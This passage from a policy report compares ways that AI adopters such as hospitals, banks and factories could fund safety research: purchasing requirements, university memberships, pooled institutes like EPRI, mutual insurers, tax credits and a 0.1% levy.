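| Area | Adopters with most reason to pay | What they might fund |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in everyday use | Hospitals, banks and other large users | Studies of their own systems alone, and of rare failures together |
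| External verification | Any industry that buys models it can't inspect | Shared tests and secure facilities for independent auditors |
| Interactions between agents | Retailers, suppliers and banks | Joint trials of agents from different companies |
| Safe learning-based control | Factories, warehouses and chemical plants | Long trials of robots and safety filters on real equipment |
| Specifications | Hospitals and grid operators | Agreed statements of what a system must never do |
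| Resilience | Organisations that can't stop work when AI fails | Their own drills, and part of the cost of comparing results |

Adopters can't be the only funders of external verification. If hospitals paid for all of it, the tests might cover only medical errors. Governments would still have to pay for tests of dangers to people who aren't customers of adopters or developers.

Adopters have less reason to fund general methods for verifying neural networks, since they would wait years for a usable product and couldn't keep the benefit to themselves. They have almost no commercial reason to pay for research on aligning future systems or on whether models help people make weapons. A large bank might still contribute out of public spirit, or because it worries about a disaster that would ruin its customers. But a research programme that needs steady funding for ten years shouldn't depend on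 such contributions.

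## By what routes could adopters pay?

Twenty hospital groups that want a joint study of rare tumours need a way to collect the money, choose the researchers and deal with a group that won't pay its share. Adopters could use any of six routes, and most of the evidence on how well they work comes from older industries such as electricity, cars and nuclear power.

| Route | Who pays | Who chooses the research | Who sees the results | What happens to free riders |
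|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing requirements | The seller, then partly its customers | Buyers set the test and the seller decides how to pass it | Whoever the contract names | They get the safer product without having bargained for it |
| University memberships and fellowships | Companies that join | Mostly the university | Usually everyone | They read the results but miss extras such as recruiting |
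| Pooled institutes | Member companies | Members and their advisers | Members first, and sometimes only members | They may lose access to the research |
| Insurance | Policyholders, through premiums | The insurer | Often only the insurer | They contribute if one insurer covers the whole industry |
| Tax incentives | The adopter and taxpayers | The adopter | The adopter, unless the law requires publication | They can still wait for others to pay |
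| A compulsory levy | Every business the law covers | A public or industry board | Everyone, if the law requires it | They have to pay or find a way to evade |

### Purchasing requirements

A hospital group could refuse to rent a diagnostic model unless the seller measured its error rate on the group's own scanners and published the result. The seller would pay for the study at first and probably recover some of the cost through its fees. The group could put this requirement in its next contract without waiting for a new law or institution.

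Most buyers are too small to insist on terms. If Comcast NBCUniversal can't get leading developers to accept liability, a family doctor has little chance of getting a special study from them. Twenty hospital groups using the same contract clause would have more influence, though they would need advice on competition law.

Buyers can also promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, an arrangement called an advance market commitment. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* recommends that the US government use such commitments where research has clear technical milestones.

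Hospitals could do the same. Suppose 20 hospital groups each promise to spend $500,000 a year for three years on a tool that catches 90% of the tumours a diagnostic model misses. A company that built the tool would have $30 million of guaranteed sales, and the hospitals would pay nothing if no one built it.

But hospitals must know what they want before they can write it into a contract, so they can't use this route to pay for research into failures that nobody has noticed. The winning company could also keep its methods secret, or tune the tool to the agreed test without making it much better for real patients.

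### University memberships and fellowships

The Stanford Center for AI Safety already offers corporate memberships for $50,000, $150,000 or $300,000 a year, according to its *Executive Overview* (2026). The members are the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, the consulting firm Accenture, and NRI. Their three memberships bring in at most $900,000 a year, less than the largest single grant from the fund for research on interacting agents. Additional sponsors include Ford, Siemens, IBM and General Electric's research arm.

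The centre's five research areas are autonomous and safety-critical systems, verification, the safety of large general-purpose models, human oversight, and governance. The overview doesn't match members to areas, so it is unclear how much company money goes to each.

Members who pay more get more influence. Those who pay $150,000 can engage with one research theme and those who pay $300,000 with two. The top members also help faculty define major projects. A company that gives additional money can ask for it to go to a particular subject or professor, but the programme's director decides how to allocate it.

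The centre publishes all results of the research its members fund, so member companies can't hide an embarrassing finding. They could still steer researchers away from a question that might produce one. An older version of the programme, described in the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Affiliates Program*, gave core members more influence through seats on the board of advisors.

Because anyone can read the research for free, the centre attracts members with other benefits, including access to students they might hire and what it calls "brand positioning". These benefits reduce free riding, but they suit large companies best, and a company that joins mainly to recruit may leave when it stops hiring. Similar programmes at Stanford charge between $15,000 and $500,000 a year, according to The Stanford Daily's *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies*.

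Funding a fellowship is a simpler route. Mace AI (2026) announced in October that it would fund a doctoral student at the University of Virginia for one academic year, with an option to renew. It didn't publish the amount. The student's laboratory studies how AI systems make decisions and how to evaluate agents. Mace AI sells tests of AI agents, so it would benefit from better evaluation methods and from greater concern about agents.

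A doctoral student whose funding must be renewed every year may avoid findings that the sponsor would dislike. A group of hospitals could reduce this risk by paying for the whole doctorate in advance and letting the university choose the topic.

### Pooled research institutes

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) shows that companies can fund research together on a large scale. In November 1965 a blackout left 30 million people in the northeastern US without electricity. Afterwards, leaders in Congress worried that such an important industry had no common planning or research. Chauncey Starr answered their call for an independent research organisation, according to EPRI.

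The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has worked with utilities since 1972. Its members now account for about 90% of American electric utility revenue, according to EnergyTech's *Electric Power Research Institute*. More than 1,400 people from the industry, universities and government advise it on what to study, according to EPRI's *Together… Shaping the Future of Energy*.

EPRI's nuclear programme alone has about $200 million a year. EPRI tells nuclear companies that an average full member gets $89 of additional funding for every dollar it puts in, which would mean that member pays about $2.2 million of the $200 million. The ratio measures how widely members share the cost, not the quality of the research.

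Smaller utilities can join for less. East Kentucky Power Cooperative's commitment for 2023 to 2025 had a minimum payment of $250,000 for non-nuclear research, according to its EPRI portfolio. It chose from a priced list of programmes on subjects such as boilers and pipes.

Utilities had unusually good reasons to cooperate. As regional monopolies, they didn't compete with each other, and state regulators let them recover research costs from their customers, according to *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), testimony from GAO, Congress's audit agency.

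Those reasons weakened in the 1990s as the industry prepared for competition. Fleishman's *Electric Utilities Making Major Cuts in R&D Spending* reports that utilities cut their research funding by about a third between 1993 and 1996. GAO found that many also moved money from shared, long-term projects to private ones with quick returns. The electricity and gas industries cut basic research by two thirds between 1995 and 1996, according to *Research Support for the Power Industry* in Issues in Science and Technology.

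An AI institute would therefore be easier to sustain in some industries than in others. A hospital group in Ohio rarely competes for patients with one in Texas, so they resemble the old utilities. Two banks that sell the same online loans have more reason to keep their findings private.

If 200 hospital groups each paid $100,000 a year, an institute would have $20 million, enough for six studies a year the size of the $3 million study on rare tumours. Fees could rise with each group's spending on AI so that small hospitals could afford to join. But the institute would probably do little fundamental research. Harvard's Belfer Center says that institutes such as EPRI partly overcome free riding, but their members still tend to avoid basic research.

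EPRI's practice of selling research by programme gives utilities a reason to join, but it would suit AI safety poorly, because a hospital that hadn't paid might go on using a model that members knew to be dangerous. An AI institute could publish all its safety findings and reserve other benefits for members, such as help testing their own systems. To limit members' influence, it could give patients and independent researchers seats on its board and let researchers publish without members' approval.

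The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a research consortium led by DARPA and the National Science Foundation. The government would pay for staff and set the direction, AI companies would provide models and computing, and universities would provide researchers. It gives adopters no role, although they could contribute money and records of real failures. Adopters would need the right to publish what those records showed, because the proposal's terms on intellectual property mention only the AI companies and the government.

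Adopters could also contribute by buying audits from an AI auditing company owned by a charity that funds research, though they would not choose the projects. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity, already combines ownership and research funding in this way. It owns Lloyd's Register, a company that inspects and certifies ships and industrial equipment, and the foundation supports public research on assuring autonomous systems.

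### Car insurers and crash tests

American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars protect people in a crash and develops safer technology. According to Trout, the insurers had crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did.

This arrangement works because insurers save money whichever company makes the safer car. A carmaker that paid for research into headlights would help its rivals, and a single driver would gain too little to pay for it. Trout puts the market share of the insurers behind the institute at 80%, so together they keep most of the savings from fewer crashes. He also cites a study that found a correlation between the institute's headlight ratings and nighttime crash rates.

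Trout (2026) says in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that crash ratings and insurers' campaign for airbags contributed to a 90% fall in road deaths per mile during the 20th century. Better roads and medical care also saved lives, so insurers account for only part of the fall. Trout considers this kind of cooperation among insurers an exception.

### A mutual insurer for AI developers

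Trout wants the law to create a similar incentive for research on AI catastrophes, but his proposal covers developers, not adopters. He works for an AI insurance company that could benefit from the proposal, though it didn't pay for his research.

The law would require only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, perhaps $2 billion of cover each, against named disasters such as the failure of critical infrastructure. They couldn't meet the requirement with a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns and uses to insure itself. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects the ordinary market to fail if the required cover goes much above $500 million.

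The developers could then form a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they didn't, the government could force insurance companies into a joint underwriting association, where they would share a risk that none of them wants to take alone. In either case, one body would probably insure all the leading developers. Each developer would have to help fund that body's research, and no rival insurer could benefit from the research without paying.

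Trout thinks such a body would fund tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for controlling untrustworthy AI agents. It wouldn't pay for an entirely new way to build AI, because that wouldn't reduce claims on products already in use.

The closest precedent is nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident, American plant operators created a mutual insurer and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and conducts research. An operator must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and the inspections affect the premium. Trout reports that critical safety incidents have fallen more than tenfold.

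Public regulators can also revoke a plant's licence, so insurance doesn't deserve all the credit. Operators already had liability insurance from an ordinary insurer at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. This suggests who owns the insurer may matter as much as whether a company has insurance.

### When does insurance reduce harm?

Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company that won't bear the full cost of an accident has less reason to prevent it. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout finds that insurance is most likely to reduce harm overall when:

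- Companies had too little reason to be careful before they bought it.
- The law is clear about who is liable, preferably without anyone having to prove carelessness.
- The insurer could lose a lot on a single policy, so it can't simply wait for claims to arrive.
- The insurer specialises in one industry or belongs to its policyholders.
- Few insurers compete, so rivals can't take the benefit of one insurer's safety work.

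Insurance depends on liability, because a company that never has to compensate anyone has little to insure. *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), published by the Institute for Law & AI, makes this point against a draft report from a California policy working group, which had suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. A separate essay from the institute adds that liability alone doesn't solve the shortage of safety research, because that research is a public good. A mutual insurer could help with both problems by charging companies for their risks and spending some of the money on shared research.

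The type of liability matters too. If a company is liable only for carelessness, courts often compare its behaviour with normal industry practice. A dominant insurer might then avoid research that would raise that standard, since a higher standard could make more of its policyholders liable.

### What would carry over to adopters?

Trout argues against a broad insurance requirement for developers and adopters. He expects insurers to spread their attention over many small policies, exclude the worst disasters and wait for claims data. Large technology companies would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. The requirement would add paperwork for small firms and produce little research.

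Studies of pollution insurance are another reason for caution. Trout cites several that associate insurance with fewer disasters, such as leaks from storage tanks, but others found little effect on frequent, smaller pollution, or even an increase. Most failures that a hospital or bank can study are of the frequent, smaller kind.

A mutual insurer for large adopters in one industry would be more promising. Suppose 100 hospital groups insure each other against harm from diagnostic AI and expect to pay $50 million a year in claims. A $3 million study that cuts claims by 10% would save them $5 million in the first year. An average group would save only $50,000, so no group would pay for the study on its own. A commercial insurer with a tenth of the market would save $500,000 a year, and its competitors would get the rest.

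The mutual would also have records of failures from every member. It could use them to decide what to study, and charge less to hospitals that adopted an effective safeguard. But it would save money only on harms that led to claims. If patients rarely learned that an AI system had missed their cancer, the mutual would have little financial reason to investigate.

### The lesson from cyber insurance

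In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers would make AI much safer. In 2012, American officials hoped cyber insurance would improve companies' security. Insurers were supposed to learn which protections worked and offer discounts to customers that used them.

Most cyber insurers based their prices on a customer's revenue and industry. They checked security through questionnaires. A company could truthfully report that it asked staff for a second proof of identity at login while leaving some old accounts unprotected. Customers therefore had little reason to expect that better security would lower their premiums. In 2019 and 2020, insurers were surprised by a sudden rise in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

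Schwarcz and Wolff think AI will be harder still to insure. Insurers have little data on AI failures, and the systems change quickly. Many businesses also rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from many of an insurer's customers at once. Insurers will probably respond by excluding some risks or limiting how much cover they sell.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed on some basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also attributes that requirement to pressure from insurers. Trout adds that even crude premiums discourage risky activity if they rise with how much a company uses AI.

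Cyber insurance has also been profitable. In 2017, despite two major international attacks, insurers' losses were only 32.4% of premiums. But insurers can cover their costs without making customers safer.

Experience with cyber insurance suggests that insurers can get businesses to adopt a proven safeguard that is easy to check, but there is much less evidence that they will pay to discover new ones. An adopter that wants research should therefore look for an insurer with a separate research budget and a duty to publish.

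Getting insurers' findings published would be difficult. Trout acknowledges that lawyers hired by cyber insurers sometimes stop investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked, in case the findings become evidence of negligence. If AI insurers did the same, they could hold the best records of AI failures in use and keep them from researchers.

### Tax incentives

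Tax incentives would let adopters choose their own research while taxpayers covered part of the cost. Trout cites two proposals to use the tax system for AI safety or security. The main difficulty is limiting the incentives to research that wouldn't have happened anyway.

The hospital group's $500,000 study of its own scanners would bring benefits of $3 million a year, so the group should do it even without a 25% tax credit, which would cost the public $125,000. The $3 million study of rare tumours is worth only $400,000 to one group, so a credit would have to cover about 87% of the cost before the group would pay the rest alone.

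A credit would work best for joint studies that are almost worthwhile without it. If 20 groups would each pay $120,000 towards that $3 million study, they would be $600,000 short, and a 20% credit would cover the difference. The credit would not stop another group from waiting for the results instead of paying.

Companies could also relabel ordinary product tests as safety research. To prevent this, the tax authority could require companies to publish their results and have an independent party describe the project, but small firms would find the paperwork expensive. Many American hospitals are non-profits that pay no income tax, so they would benefit only if the government paid the tax credit in cash.

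### What would a 0.1% levy raise?

A compulsory levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million for every $100 billion of adopters' annual spending on AI. Gartner forecasts that users will spend $64 billion on AI models and platforms in 2026, on which the levy would raise $64 million. It would raise $2.6 billion on the $2.6 trillion that Gartner forecasts for all AI spending, but that total includes technology companies' own spending, so it is the wrong base for a charge on adopters.

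A levy of $64 million a year would be large compared with several existing programmes. The table shows how long the levy would take to raise each programme's whole budget, with pounds converted at $1.30.

| Programme | Budget | Time to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Research on interacting agents, funded by Google DeepMind and others | Up to $10 million | 2 months |
| US awards for safe learning-enabled systems | $10.9 million | 2 months |
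| UK Alignment Project | £27 million | 7 months |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI, mainly verification | £59 million | 14 months |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution for alignment | $160 million | 2.5 years |
| Coefficient Giving's planned AI grants for 2026 | About $1 billion | 16 years |

The levy would be less than a third of EPRI's nuclear research budget, so it isn't extravagant for an industry. It would make a big difference to deployment-stage research or safe learning-based control, but a much smaller one to alignment.

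Revenue would grow with adopters' spending, which is useful if more use of AI creates more need for research. But revenue could fall if the price of AI dropped faster than its use grew. The fund would need to keep a reserve to support researchers whose trials run for several years.

Collecting the levy from sellers would spare small firms most of the work. A business that spends $10,000 a year on AI would owe $10, which is less than the cost of filling in a form. A model developer could add the charge to its bills and make one payment for all its customers.

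Some adopters would escape the charge. A hospital that runs an open-weight model itself may have no seller to collect it. A software company could call its product a scheduling system and treat the AI inside as free. The government could also tax rented computing, but it would then have to separate AI from other uses. A low rate would limit avoidance, because few companies would restructure a contract to avoid paying $1,000 on every $1 million.

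A flat levy also gives nobody a reason to be more careful. The American fund for oil spills gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel, which careful and reckless companies pay at the same rate. Trout considers this a reasonable way to compensate victims only alongside strict regulation. An AI research levy would likewise have to supplement adopters' duty to check their own systems, not replace it, and the law should make this explicit.

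Control of the money would probably cause the most argument. If the largest contributors chose the projects, they might favour research that helped their products and avoid studies that compared those products. A public board could include small adopters, patients, workers and independent scientists, and a rule could require every result to be published. A federal regulator had to approve the programme and budget of the Gas Research Institute, a body similar to EPRI, each year. Annual approval gives the public some control but could make a ten-year project hard to plan.

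### Which route suits which research?

Adopters of safe learning-based control could jointly fund an institute to run long trials, with help from insurers. Factories and chemical plants have the equipment for these trials, and insurers that cover workplace injuries would gain from fewer robot accidents. Trout reports that American injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after the law made employers liable and insurers sent inspectors and engineers into workplaces. Safer technology also contributed, but this approach suits robot injuries well because they are usually easy to notice and someone has to pay for them.

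Showing that a robot's collision rate is below one in 10,000 would take 5,000 hours of robot time, which would cost $1 million at a hypothetical $200 an hour. Ten manufacturers that buy the robots could pay $100,000 each, and an institute modelled on the one car insurers fund could publish ratings of competing robots. Manufacturers that compete with each other would be more likely to pay for these tests than to share details of how they use the robots.

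Verification needs several funding routes because different customers want different parts of it. A bank can require a seller to prove that an agent can't move money without approval, and a seller that wants the contract has a reason to do the work. General methods for verifying neural networks suit university memberships better. One $50,000 membership fee is about five times the computing cost of the annual verification competition.

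Shared facilities for checking other people's models are a better use of a levy. They protect many people who will never buy the model, and auditors funded by a levy would depend less on the companies they check. Adopters in one country could pay for the facilities there, but developers would still have to give auditors access, either voluntarily or because a law required it.

For deployment-stage research, the most useful starting point is an institute in each industry that adopters fund jointly. Its members already hold the outcome records this research needs. They could also add a standard clause to their contracts requiring sellers to provide logs and details of model updates.

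Small medical practices and businesses would be missing from such an institute unless someone else paid for them to take part. A levy could cover their membership and the cost of collecting their reports. An institute that studied only large hospitals might never discover that a diagnostic model fails more often on older equipment in village clinics.
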